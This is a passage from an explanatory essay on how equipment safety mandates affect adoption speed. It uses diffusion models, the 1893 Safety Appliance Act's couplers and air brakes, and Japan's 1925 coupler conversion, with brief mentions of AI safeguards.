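# Mandated safety equipment and the speed of technology adoption: railroads, motor vehicles, elevators and AI safeguards

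## What is an equipment mandate, and how is the speed of adoption measured?

An equipment mandate is a legal rule that bars people from selling or using a product unless it has a specified safety device or performs a specified safety function. Since the nineteenth century, American governments have required automatic couplers and air brakes on trains, airbags and electronic stability control in cars, and speed governors and door locks on elevators. Lawmakers have begun to apply the same idea to AI systems, with rules about safeguards such as content marking and shutdown procedures.

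Opinions about how equipment mandates affect the pace of technology vary considerably by industry. People often credit the federal Safety Appliance Act of 1893 with spreading air brakes across American freight trains. Critics of elevator codes argue that requiring a separate room for the hoisting machine held back newer elevators that don't need one. These opinions differ partly because the rules were written differently and partly because "adoption" means something different in each case.

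### Kinds of rule

Rules for fire doors in an apartment building illustrate the main types of equipment mandate. A design standard, also called a prescriptive standard, fixes how the device must be built, such as a door of solid oak two inches thick. A performance standard fixes what the device must achieve in a test and leaves the design open. For example, a door of any material would comply if it held back a fire for one hour. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, describes a performance standard as a goal that regulated firms must reach, often marked by a threshold. A technology-forcing rule sets a performance level that no product on the market yet reaches, such as four hours when the best door on sale lasts two.

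Legal scholars sometimes use "technology forcing" more loosely. Mashaw and Harfst apply it to any innovation that manufacturers would not pursue on their own, even one that already exists, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a history of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes US vehicle safety standards. By their definition, a law that makes reluctant landlords buy ordinary oak doors is also technology forcing. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of speed, because a rule requiring something nobody makes can fail in ways that a rule requiring an existing product cannot.

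Lead time is the period between when a rule is made and when people must comply. If a city passes a law in January requiring smoke alarms in every home built from the following January, builders have a lead time of one year. Retrofitting means adding the device to units already in use, as when a landlord installs an alarm in a flat built in 1960.

Design standards attract the most criticism. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, objects that they choose one compliance technology for every business and often discourage or even outlaw alternatives. Critics of the elevator codes make essentially the same objection. Mashaw and Harfst add that NHTSA's early design-specific rules took a lot of work to defend and to keep up with technical change. With a design standard, however, a builder knows exactly what to buy and an inspector knows exactly what to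 look for. Many rules combine design and performance standards. For small airplanes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has broad performance-based regulations, which manufacturers meet through "detailed design standards" that are as specific as the old prescriptive rules but suited to the particular aircraft.

### Three speeds

"Adoption" can mean the spread of the safety device, the spread of the host technology that carries it (the train, car, elevator or AI system), or the arrival of the next, better device. The same rule can speed up one of these and slow another.

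Suppose a rule requires an airbag in every new car and adds a few hundred dollars to the price. Airbags spread faster, since every new car must have one. But some buyers put off replacing their old cars, which slows the spread of new cars and offsets some of the gain in airbags, because the old cars have none. If the rule is so detailed that no other kind of restraint could qualify, engineers also have little reason to develop an alternative. The praise for the air brake law and the complaint about elevator codes could both be correct, because the praise is about the spread of a device and the complaint is mostly about the arrival of a successor.

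### The S-shaped curve

The spread of a new device usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. In the classic case, from *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted growth curves, area by area, to the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Griliches (1960) described adoption as starting slowly, speeding up until about the midpoint, and then slowing as use approaches its final level. He noted the same pattern for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

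The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(c + b(t − t₀))))

Here P(t) is the share of adopters in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The date of origin, t₀, is the start of adoption, which Griliches defined as the year when the share reached 10%. The constant c sets the height of the curve at that date, and b sets the speed of adoption. Rearranging gives a straight line, ln(P / (K − P)) = c + b(t − t₀), so a researcher who knows K and t₀ can estimate b and c with an ordinary regression. If the ceiling is 100%, adoption takes about 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90%, or just under nine years when b is 0.5.

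These numbers depend largely on money. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2020), a review of this literature, reports that the date of origin for hybrid corn ranged from 1935 in parts of Iowa to 1949 in parts of Alabama, and that farmers adopted faster, and in the end more completely, where hybrids raised yields most. It also summarises a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms adopted faster when the innovation was more profitable and more slowly when it needed a larger investment. The curve steepens in the middle partly because quality tends to improve and the cost of adopting tends to fall as use grows.

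A mandate can therefore make adoption start earlier, speed it up by giving manufacturers a large, certain market, or raise the level it eventually reaches. Left to the market, a device that mainly protects people other than its buyer might level off at 60% adoption. In that case, there is no meaningful number of years by which the mandate sped up adoption, because the last 40% would never have come without it.

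### From new units to units in use

Adoption can be measured by the new-unit share, which is the percentage of newly made units that carry the device, or by the stock share, which is the percentage of all units in use that carry it. A rule on new products directly affects the new-unit share, but safety depends on the stock share, which lags because old units stay in service.

The stock share is an average over yearly cohorts, a cohort being all the units sold in one year:

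S(T) = Σ N(T − a) · r(a) · s(T − a) / Σ N(T − a) · r(a)

Both sums run over all ages a from zero up. N(y) is the number of units sold in year y, r(a) is the fraction of units that survive to age a, and s(y) is the new-unit share in year y. The formula assumes no retrofits. If sales are constant and every unit lasts exactly 20 years, the stock share is the simple average of the last 20 new-unit shares.

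In that simple case, without a rule, the device's share of new units rises by one fifteenth a year, from zero in year 0 to 100% in year 15. A straight line replaces the S-curve to keep the arithmetic easy. With a rule, the share follows the same path through year 4, and every new unit must carry the device from year 5.

| Year | New-unit share, no rule | New-unit share, rule | Stock share, no rule | Stock share, rule |
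|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 100% | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% | 18% | 33% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 58% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 83% |
| 23 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| 29 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Because one cohort is a twentieth of the stock, the stock share reaches 95% when the units without the device add up to no more than one cohort. Without the rule, this happens in year 29, when the oldest units in service date from year 10. The cohorts of years 10 to 14 lack the device in 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 fifteenths of their units, which adds up to exactly one cohort. With the rule, the last incomplete cohort is year 4, in which eleven fifteenths of units lack the device. Adding the units without it from year 3 would exceed the limit, so the stock share reaches 95% only when the year 3 units are gone, in year 23. The rule brings full coverage of new units forward by ten years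 and 95% coverage of the stock by six.

The six-year gain depends on measuring at 95%. The stock share reaches one half in year 17 without the rule and in year 14 with it, a gain of three years. It reaches 100% in year 34 without the rule and in year 24 with it, a gain of the full ten. So a claim that a mandate sped up adoption by some number of years means little unless the speaker gives the share and says whether it is a share of new units or of all units.

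The same arithmetic shows that the device spreads more slowly when owners replace the host technology less often. If the rule made new units so expensive that owners kept each one for 22 years instead of 20, the stock would reach 95% in year 25, and a third of the gain would be lost. Retrofitting speeds adoption, but to have the device on every unit by year 10, owners would have to fit it to two thirds of the stock, which is more than thirteen years' worth of sales.

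Twenty years is a reasonable estimate of a car's life. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports that Americans had 289 million light vehicles in operation, registered a little over 16 million new ones in 2024 and scrapped 4.5% of the fleet a year. Dividing the fleet by new registrations gives about 18 years of service, and the scrappage rate implies about 22. If every car lasted exactly 20 years, the average age would be about ten, but it is 12.8 because lifetimes vary and some cars last for decades. These older cars delay the last few percent of adoption. *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy* (Keith, Houston and Naumov, 2019) gives the same durability as the reason the real-world effect of changing fuel economy rules for new vehicles is not obvious. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015),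 from the insurance industry's Highway Loss Data Institute, put the gain from a hypothetical mandate for front crash prevention systems at six years, the same as in the invented example.

### What would have happened without the rule

The example gives a clear answer only because it includes adoption both with and without the mandate. With a real mandate, such as an airbag rule, researchers can count the cars that had airbags after it took effect, but they cannot observe how many would have had them without it. Adoption without the mandate is called the counterfactual, and every claim about a mandate's effect on the speed of adoption depends on an estimate of it.

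Rules tend to arrive when adoption is already well under way, which makes their effect hard to measure. Mashaw and Harfst concluded in 2017 that NHTSA's rules since about 2000 had largely required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install in substantial numbers, sometimes in nearly all new vehicles. They thought many of these technologies might have become almost universal without the agency. Carmakers had little reason to fight such rules, which helps explain why these were the rules that got through. Suppose the rule in the example took effect in year 12, when 80% of new units already carried the device. The stock share would then reach 95% in year 28 instead of year 29. Someone who looked only at the dates would see that all new units carried the device in the year the law took effect and that the stock share rose steadily afterwards, and could easily credit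 the law with all of it.

Legislators tend to require devices that work and that firms can afford to build, and those would probably have spread quickly anyway. Zoepf and Heywood (2012), in *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology*, fitted logistic curves to a wide range of car features. They found that required safety and emissions equipment spread faster than optional features, but found no clear causal link between an early requirement and rapid growth. They also found that the time from a feature's introduction to its fastest growth had been falling for all kinds of features, to about ten years. Comparing a recent mandated device with an older voluntary one would therefore make the mandate seem to speed adoption even if it had no effect.

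Firms that act before the deadline bias the estimate the other way. A manufacturer with a deadline in year 5 starts redesigning its models in year 3, or earlier if it expects the rule before the regulator has written it. The new-unit share in years 3 and 4 then already includes some of the rule's effect, so an analyst who extends the curve from those years to estimate the no-rule path will underestimate that effect. Counting only from the effective date also underestimates it.

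Researchers have several ways to estimate how adoption would have gone without the rule, none of them very good. They can extend the adoption curve from a period before anyone expected a rule, but such early data are sparse and the final level of adoption has to be guessed. They can compare places with and without the rule, though a manufacturer that sells in both may build one model for all its customers. Or they can compare the device with a similar one that no law required, if there is one.

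Slow adoption alone is not evidence that a rule got in the way. Farm tractors came on the American market in 1910 and took until about 1960 to replace horses, which long puzzled economists. Stokey cites work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showing that the costs of tractors, horses and labour account well for the pace. Farmers switched quickly once rising wages made it profitable.

The hardest counterfactual to establish is whether a better device would have been developed without the mandate. Researchers can use sales figures to study whether a mandate sped up or delayed airbags, but there are no sales figures for a device that nobody developed because the law had already settled on the old one. The best evidence in that case usually comes from countries with a different rule.

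## Did the Safety Appliance Act speed up couplers and air brakes?

American railroads offer a good test of an equipment mandate because federal officials counted the equipment both before and after Congress required it. In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railroads, found automatic brakes on fewer than one freight car in twelve. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893, and by 1910 almost every freight car had automatic brakes and automatic couplers, the devices that join one car to the next. The Act may not account for the whole change, because some railroads had started installing the equipment years earlier and the ICC postponed the Act's main deadline twice.

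### The old equipment and the new

In the 1880s workers joined most freight cars with a link and a pin. Each end of a car had a drawbar, a heavy bar with a hollow pocket. As one car rolled towards another, a brakeman stood between them, steered a loose iron link into the pocket and dropped a pin through it when the cars met. A slow brakeman could lose fingers or a hand, and one who stumbled could fall under the wheels. To separate the cars, someone had to step between them again and pull the pin. Drawbar heights varied from car to car, and many cars had no handholds. McDonald (1993) writes in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a Federal Railroad Administration history, that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he was missing.

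Stopping a freight train was dangerous too. Brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars and turned a wheel on each one to apply its brakes. Some fell, and others hit bridges or overhead obstructions. McDonald reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

The automatic coupler that Ely Janney patented in 1873 works like two hooked hands. Each coupler has a hinged jaw called a knuckle. When two cars come together, the knuckle swings shut around the other car's knuckle and a lock drops into place behind it. To separate the cars, a worker standing at the side lifts the lock with a rod, so nobody has to go between them. The new couplers fitted tightly, without the slack of the old links, so cars needed springs behind the couplers to absorb the jerks. Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, considered close coupling practical only with those springs.

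George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. The engineer, who drove the locomotive, applied the brakes by sending compressed air down a pipe. If the train broke in two, so did the pipe, and the engineer could no longer brake. Within a few years Westinghouse reversed the arrangement, so that air pressure held the brakes off and a loss of pressure put them on. In this automatic brake, each car has a reservoir of compressed air, a brake cylinder and a "triple valve", which connects them to a pipe running the length of the train. While the pressure in the pipe is high, the valve fills the reservoir and keeps the cylinder empty. When the engineer lets air out of the pipe, the valve shifts, and air flows from the reservoir into the cylinder and presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Pumping the pipe up again releases the brakes and refills the reservoir. If the train breaks apart,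 air escapes from the pipe and every car brakes automatically.

### Why freight trains lagged behind passenger trains

Passenger trains adopted the air brake quickly and without a federal law. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) describes the change as virtually complete by 1877. ICC figures for 1889 show automatic brakes on 7,706 of 8,079 passenger locomotives (95%) and 23,540 of 25,665 passenger cars (92%). (Usselman's notes give the same counts but swap the two percentages.) Fewer than 8% of freight cars had automatic brakes.

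The public worried most about passengers. Usselman's notes cite a history of the railroad safety movement in which concern about passenger trains came first and concern about freight trains grew only after the air brake existed. Railroads also owned slightly over a million freight cars in 1889, about forty times the number of passenger cars. They hauled one another's freight cars, a practice called interchange, so a single train mixed equipment from many owners. A company that bought brakes for its own cars sent many of them out in other companies' trains and hauled unbraked cars in return. The brakes also needed an unbroken air pipe back to the locomotive, so a single car without a pipe cut off every car behind it.

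Managers also doubted that the brakes would pay. Air brakes let freight trains run faster, but railroad officials argued through the 1870s and 1880s about whether faster freight was worth having. The economist Albert Fishlow later calculated that air brakes had raised railroad productivity much less than steel rails had, and suggested that the companies were rational to delay. Usselman replies that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but that letters and trade journals show the managers did not understand the economic effects at the time, so such a calculation could not have been their reason for delaying.

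Preventing deaths and injuries gave railroads even less financial reason to buy the equipment. The historian Mark Aldrich reports that, around 1900, only about half of fatally injured workers' families recovered anything, and that the average payment was about half a year's pay. He estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before Congress changed the liability law in 1908. At $200 per death, the 310 trainmen who died coupling cars in 1893 cost the whole industry about $62,000, or roughly five cents for each locomotive and car in service. Injuries added to the cost, but a company considering only its own finances would not have re-equipped a fleet to avoid these costs.

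Air brakes also had a technical problem on long freight trains. When an engineer opened the valve at the front, the pressure dropped there first and only much later at the rear. The front cars braked first, and the back cars, still rolling, slammed into them. By early 1886 the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad had received letters about these shocks from senior officials of the Union Pacific, the Southern Pacific and the Santa Fe, all of which had experience with the brake.

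The Burlington was already studying air brakes in 1884, when one of its officials, Godfrey Rhodes, collected testimony about them from his subordinates. That year he also became chairman of a committee on brakes at the Master Car-Builders' Association, through which railroads agreed on standards for cars. Several inventors were by then offering rivals to the Westinghouse brake, some of which worked through chains or through the couplers. The committee tested competing brakes on the Burlington's track in 1886 and 1887. The tests showed that the brakes at the rear of a long train took hold later than those at the front, and by the autumn of 1887 Westinghouse had redesigned the brake. In an emergency, a wider pipe carried a drop in air pressure down the whole train almost at once. When the drop reached a car, a modified triple valve let air from the pipe straight into that car's brake cylinder.

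The freight air brake that railroads eventually adopted therefore dates from late 1887. The low share in 1889 looks less like stubbornness given that this version was less than two years old. Usselman argues that most railroads equipped their freight trains only after they had developed ways of deciding such matters together, because interchange meant that each company could no longer judge new equipment independently. The committee's trials were one of those ways.

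### Early movers and state laws

The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific bought freight air brakes in the early 1880s, before the Act required them. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for the western companies to act together, and Westinghouse had refined the brake for mountain routes. According to historical notes from Stanford University, which cite a company letter of February 1891, 75% to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes. Lines that specialised in fast freight also used them, and the Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars that carried valuable livestock. Like Griliches's corn farmers, railroads adopted first where they stood to gain most.

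The national average doesn't show what each railroad chose. When fewer than a tenth of the country's freight cars had air brakes, the Northern Pacific, a large railroad, had nearly finished equipping its cars, while most other railroads had barely begun.

The adoption of couplers was messier. Inventors submitted a flood of designs to the Patent Office, and by the mid-1880s several states had passed railroad safety laws. ICC commissioner McChord (1913), in his address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, says that the state coupler laws made things worse because they led railroads to adopt different couplers in different states. A car that met one state's law could have a coupler that did not match those on cars in the next state. In 1887 the Master Car-Builders adopted a standard outline for the coupler's working face so that couplers of different makes could lock together. The popular reference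 site HowStuffWorks says that many "Janney" couplers of the 1890s still would not join one another, and that a prudent conductor might carry a dozen spare knuckles.

These conflicts gave the companies a reason to want one national rule, though many still opposed the bills before Congress. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that action was needed. Usselman's sources, including congressional hearings in 1890 and 1892, record plenty of railroad opposition to safety legislation. Both can be true, since a company may prefer one rule to several and still want a weaker rule or a later date.

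### What Congress required

In *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (March 1893), the U.S. Congress gave railroads in interstate commerce four years and ten months, until 1 January 1898, to fit couplers and brakes. After that, a railroad could not use a car in interstate traffic unless its couplers locked automatically on impact and workers could release them without going between the cars.

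The brake rule was looser than the coupler rule. Each locomotive needed a power brake on its driving wheels and the equipment to work the train's brakes. Each train also needed a "sufficient number" of braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen on the roofs, but the Act did not specify that number.

The coupler and brake requirements are performance standards, and the Act names neither Janney nor Westinghouse. For drawbar height, Congress chose a design standard, because almost any height would work as long as everyone used the same one. It gave the American Railway Association ninety days to pick the height, and the ICC would pick one if the association failed. The association picked one, and the ICC made it binding in June 1893. From 1 July 1895, every car in interstate traffic had to match that height and have grab irons, the handholds that steadied workers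 coupling cars.

Railroads owed $100 for each violation, at a time when a new freight car cost a little over $500. Congress also let a railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with air brakes refuse cars without them from connecting lines, which put pressure on companies that were falling behind. The Act also limited "assumption of risk", a defence that railroads often used in court, under which a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job could be denied compensation. Railroads could no longer use this defence when unlawful equipment caused the injury, even if the worker had known that the equipment was unlawful. In 1908 the Supreme Court went further and held, in a case against the St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway, that a railroad could not excuse a violation by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

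The Act also let the ICC extend the deadline for good cause. A depression began in 1893, and many of the railroads that applied for more time told the ICC that it had kept them from buying brakes. About 70% of railway stock paid no dividend in the year to June 1895, according to *Our Railways*, a summary of the ICC's report in the Ann Arbor Register. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* says the railroads could not afford to take the unequipped cars out of service. The ICC first moved the deadline to January 1900. A second order, dated 21 December 1899, added seven months, according to the entry *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* in the Monthly Catalog, a government index. The coupler and brake rules took full effect on 1 August 1900, seven years and five months after Congress passed them.

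The original brake rule did not work. McChord calls its word "sufficient" too indefinite to enforce. In 1903 Congress replaced the rule with a requirement that at least 50% of the cars in each train be braked, gave the ICC power to raise that minimum, and extended the law to all cars used on interstate lines, whether or not they were carrying interstate goods. The ICC ordered an increase to 75% in November 1905 and to 85% in June 1910.

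A third Act, in April 1910, covered ladders, sill steps, running boards and hand brakes, and required the ICC to set their number, dimensions and position. Railroads already fitted much of this equipment, but McChord says its placement varied so much that the variation itself endangered workers. A design standard was appropriate because someone reaching for a ladder in the dark needs it to be where it was on the last car.

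### How fast the equipment spread

In some years the ICC counted only freight cars, and in others it counted all locomotives and cars together. This has little effect on the trend, because freight cars made up more than nine tenths of the total. The table draws on Usselman and Webb for 1889, McChord for 1893, *Railway Equipment* for 1903, Webb again for 1910, and the ICC's returns for 1890 and 1896.

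| Year | Train brakes | Automatic couplers |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% of freight cars | under 8% of all locomotives and cars |
| 1890 | under 10% of freight cars | about 10% of freight cars |
| 1893 | no figure | about 23% of all locomotives and cars |
| 1896 | about 31% of freight cars | about 41% of all locomotives and cars |
| 1903 | 81% of all locomotives and cars | 99% of all locomotives and cars |
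| 1910 | 99% of freight cars | 99% of all locomotives and cars |

The coupler's share rose from 8% in 1889 to 23% in 1893, before the Act could have had any direct effect. Fitting the previous section's logistic curve to those two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a speed b of about 0.31 and a rough projection of 43% for 1896. The ICC counted 41%. Three years after Congress acted, railroads were fitting couplers at about the same pace as before.

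After 1896, actual adoption moved ahead of the curve. The curve gives 87% for 1903, when the true figure was 98.5%, and does not reach 98.5% until about 1910. By that measure, the Act brought near-complete coverage forward by about seven years.

This estimate is fragile. McChord's figures for 1893 are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, and the rounding alone could move the prediction for 1903 anywhere from about 71% to 94%. A curve through the more exact count of 1896 instead gives 85%. Seven years may be too low, because the ICC began its campaign in 1889 and Congress held hearings the next year, so railroads may have fitted some of the early couplers in expectation of a law. It may also be too high, because the economy recovered strongly after 1897, and railroads buying large numbers of new cars would have raised the share even without an Act.

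New cars cannot account for all of the change, though. About 790,000 locomotives and cars lacked automatic couplers in 1896, and fewer than 27,000 lacked them in 1903. If a car lasted about twenty years, seven years of ordinary retirement would have removed at most 470,000 of the old ones. Railroads must have refitted about 300,000 more or scrapped them early. A company that adopts a device voluntarily usually puts it on new cars and lets the old ones wear out. We would expect companies to refit so many old cars if they faced a date after which those cars could not legally move.

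Railroads adopted train brakes more slowly than automatic couplers. The two were about equally common in 1889, and the Act set the same deadline for both, but it required couplers on every car and brakes on only an unspecified number of cars in each train. By June 1903, 99% of locomotives and cars had automatic couplers and 81% had train brakes. Differences in cost may explain some of the gap, because a brake set needs a reservoir, a cylinder, a valve and piping, but the gap is also consistent with the stricter coupler rule speeding up adoption.

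The later minimum percentages of cars with train brakes mostly followed what railroads were already doing. When Congress set the 50% minimum in March 1903, railroads had already put train brakes on about four fifths of their equipment. The minimum applied to each train, so a railroad needed brakes on more than half its fleet to comply reliably. If forty-car trains were assembled at random from a fleet with brakes on two thirds of its cars, only about one train in a hundred would fall short. Most railroads were well past two thirds. The rule mainly affected trains that companies had assembled badly or ran on hand brakes despite having cars with train brakes in them. By 1910, when the ICC raised the minimum to 85%, only 27,809 of 2,135,121 freight cars still lacked train brakes.

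Some of the installed equipment did not work properly. The ICC appointed its first inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. Its inspectors found defects in about 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined in 1904 and 45 of every 1,000 in 1911. The adoption figures for the early 1900s therefore overstate how many trainmen had a reliable coupler, and some of the gain in safety after 1904 came from repairs rather than wider adoption.

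### Deaths and injuries

McDonald's table of casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, with the number of trainmen employed, allows a rate for each year:

| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1895 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1896 | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1898 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
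| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1903 | 0.83 | 11.9 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1905 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| 1906 | 0.93 | 12.6 |
| 1907 | 0.86 | 12.8 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate fell by about 60% from 1893 to 1908, but more than half of that fall came between 1893 and 1894, when the Act's deadline was still years away and couplers were spreading at their ordinary pace. The depression explains that drop better than the Act does. Railroads cut the number of trainmen by 11% that year. Aldrich observes that work became more dangerous in booms, when companies ran at full capacity and hired many new people, and a slump reverses both. The 1908 rate was also recorded in a slump, with 11% fewer trainmen than in 1907. Between 1893 and 1907, both years of high employment, the death rate halved.

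The injury rate is better evidence that the Act had an effect. It fell slowly to 28.3 per 1,000 by 1899, dropped to 19.9 in 1900 and 11.4 in 1901, and then stayed between about 11 and 14 for the rest of the period. The ICC's years ended on 30 June, so the 1901 figure covers almost exactly the first year in which the coupler rule was fully in force. Over the same two years railroads took on 17% more trainmen, which should have made the work more dangerous. The late fall also makes mechanical sense, because two cars couple automatically only if both have the new coupler. If cars met at random, both would have had it about 17% of the time at the 1896 share and about 97% of the time at the 1903 share.

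A comparison with Britain, where the Act did not apply, points the same way. By Aldrich's figures, British trainmen's death rate from coupling fell by about a tenth between 1895 and 1901, from 0.83 to 0.74 per 1,000. The American rate fell by about a third, from 1.20 to 0.78, even though American trainmen's death rate from all causes rose by 14%. Deaths from falls off cars and from overhead obstructions, the dangers of hand braking, fell by 17%.

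Deaths from coupling fell less than injuries did. The *Railway Age Gazette* suggested in 1910 that better reporting had hidden part of the improvement, which is plausible because the ICC had only recently begun collecting the figures. McChord divides casualties by the amount of equipment and finds a larger drop, from 333 coupling deaths per million locomotives and cars in 1893 to 87 in 1911. His figures cover all employees and start from the same dangerous year, so the depression complicates them too. He also points out that trains grew heavier and yards more crowded over the period, which made the work more dangerous.

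### Did the law cause the spread or ratify it?

The argument that the Act only ratified a change already under way starts with the order of events. Westinghouse had a working freight brake more than five years before the Act. By the time it passed, the Master Car-Builders had their standard coupler outline and the Northern Pacific had fitted air brakes to most of its cars. Aldrich says railroads began installing the equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety, and he treats the Act as one of several influences. McChord, who enforced the law and had reason to praise it, also said the couplers and brakes had repaid the railroads abundantly through faster handling, heavier cars and longer trains. Railroads would presumably have discovered these benefits without the Act.

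Fishlow's calculation is evidence against this. If air brakes added little to productivity, most railroads had no strong reason to fit them, and adoption might have levelled off once the mountain lines and the fast freight companies had the brakes they wanted. The Act would then have raised the final level of adoption as well as its speed.

The railroads' applications for more time are the most direct evidence that the law made them move faster than they otherwise would have, since a railroad about to finish on its own schedule would not have needed to ask. Their opposition at the hearings, their refitting of old cars, and the sudden fall in injuries when the postponements ended are also consistent with this.

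Railroads were already adopting couplers, and the Act probably brought near-complete coverage forward by several years, mostly after 1896, by forcing companies to deal with their old cars. The case that the Act sped up air brakes is weaker, although people usually credit it for them. The share of cars with air brakes rose from about 31% to 81% between 1896 and 1903, but the ICC could not enforce the brake rule. Railroads may have feared a strict reading of "sufficient", or worried that other lines would refuse their unbraked cars. They may equally have found, as traffic recovered, that the redesigned brake was worth the money.

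## Does a mandate matter more when equipment has to work together?

An automatic coupler is little use to a brakeman unless the next car has one too. Most safety equipment works on its own, which is a reason to expect a legal deadline to speed up the adoption of couplers more than that of such equipment. Japan converted most of its freight cars in a single day in 1925, while European railways have been trying, on and off, to introduce an automatic freight coupler since at least the 1970s.

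### When one more coupler pays

Suppose a share p of freight cars has the new coupler and cars are paired at random. The chance that both cars in a coupling have it is p². When a tenth of cars have the coupler, only 1% of couplings are automatic. This rises to 25% when half of cars have it and 81% when nine tenths do.

Suppose a coupler would earn a car's owner b over its life if every other car had one, and fitting it costs c. If only a share p of the other cars have couplers, the owner can expect to earn p × b, so fitting one is profitable when p is greater than c/b. If b is $100 and c is $40, the threshold is 40%. An owner who fits a coupler below that share loses money, so nobody wants to go first, although every remaining owner would gain by fitting one once the share passed 40%. A fully converted fleet would be $60 a car better off than an unconverted one.

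Each newly fitted car also gives the cars that already have the coupler one more car to couple with, which is worth a further p × b to their owners. In the example, fitting one more car benefits the industry as a whole once the share passes 20%, but the owner who pays for it has no net gain until the share passes 40%. If a rule raised the share past 40%, Congress could repeal it and the remaining owners would still fit the coupler. A deadline that owners believe in might hardly need enforcing, because they would expect nearly every car to have the coupler, and at that share fitting one is worth the cost.

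In the example so far, a mismatch costs nothing because workers can still join the two cars by hand. If instead each owner of a new coupler loses d when all the couplers it meets are old, the threshold rises to (c + d)/(b + d). The threshold is 70% when d is $100 and 90% when d is $500. When old and new couplers cannot join at all, d is very large and the whole fleet has to change at once.

American railroads could switch more easily. Many early knuckles had a slot and a hole that took the old link and pin, so mixed pairs of cars could still run. That probably helps explain why the share of American equipment with automatic couplers climbed steadily from 8% in 1889 to 41% in 1896, rather than stalling as it should have with a high threshold. American cars also didn't mix entirely at random, and a railroad that kept its cars on its own line could bring p close to 100% there without waiting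 for other railroads.

Economists worked out the general theory in the 1980s. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied network externalities, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that if all the firms in an industry had the same preferences and knew it, the industry could not get stuck with an inferior standard, since each firm could count on the others to switch. If firms were unsure of one another's preferences, the industry could get stuck, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. A year later they showed that an industry can also rush to a new standard and strand users of the old one. Katz and Shapiro found that a technology with a sponsor willing to subsidise early users can beat a better one that has no sponsor.

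A mandate can therefore overcome the inertia, but it can also pick the wrong standard, and the threshold then makes that standard hard to replace. A better coupler would start at p = 0, while the old one would already work with the whole fleet.

### Japan's change in 1925

Outside the northern island of Hokkaido, Japanese trains had screw or link couplers, which injured and killed workers and tended to come apart on steep grades. The National Railways decided in 1919 to replace them. *Consolidating the Transportation System (1922-1937)* (Aoki 1993) describes six years of preparation. The railways bought most of the new couplers from the United States. Crews drilled the holes and fitted the housings in advance. Freight cars were always on the move, so from 1923 they carried their new couplers hung from the underframe. Workers practised the swap for days.

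Japan's railways switched nearly all their passenger coaches to automatic couplers between 1 and 10 July 1925. On 17 July they stopped all freight trains on Honshu and most of Shikoku for 24 hours, and crews at stations across both islands changed the freight cars' couplers between 5 a.m. and 7 p.m. Kyushu followed on 20 July. Two isolated lines on Shikoku could wait until 1926 and 1927 because their cars did not meet the others. Even Hokkaido, which already had automatic couplers, had to raise them from 660 to 880 millimetres above the rails in August 1924 to match the new national height.

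The standard freight train load on the main lines rose from 600–700 tons to 900–1,000 tons. Freight-car ferries between Honshu and Hokkaido began running in August 1925, within weeks of the change.

The same railways decided in the same year, 1919, to fit air brakes to their freight cars, but they did so gradually. Installation began in 1921, three quarters of freight trains had brake cylinders by 1930, and the work finished in 1933. An air-braked car can still run in a train without air brakes, but a car with the new coupler could not easily join one with the old. The difference in cost may have mattered too, but the two timetables are what we would expect from the model.

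Japan's experience is better evidence for coordination than for mandates. The National Railways owned most of the cars, so it could order the work itself. The government did compel private railroads that connected directly with the national network to change their freight cars, and Aoki notes that the Railway Ministry helped them pay.

Japan also had a standard it couldn't change, its narrow-gauge track. In 1918 the government gave up a plan to widen the track to standard gauge. The narrow gauge limited the size and power of Japanese locomotives for decades, and Aoki thinks the decision put the main lines behind the rest of the world. Crews could prepare a car for a new coupler years in advance and then finish the job in a day, but they couldn't convert thousands of miles of track that way.

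### Europe's second attempt

Most freight wagons in the European Union are still coupled by hand, according to Rollingstock World's *DAC trial introduction to begin in Europe in 2026*. A worker steps between two wagons, lifts a heavy shackle over a hook and tightens a screw.

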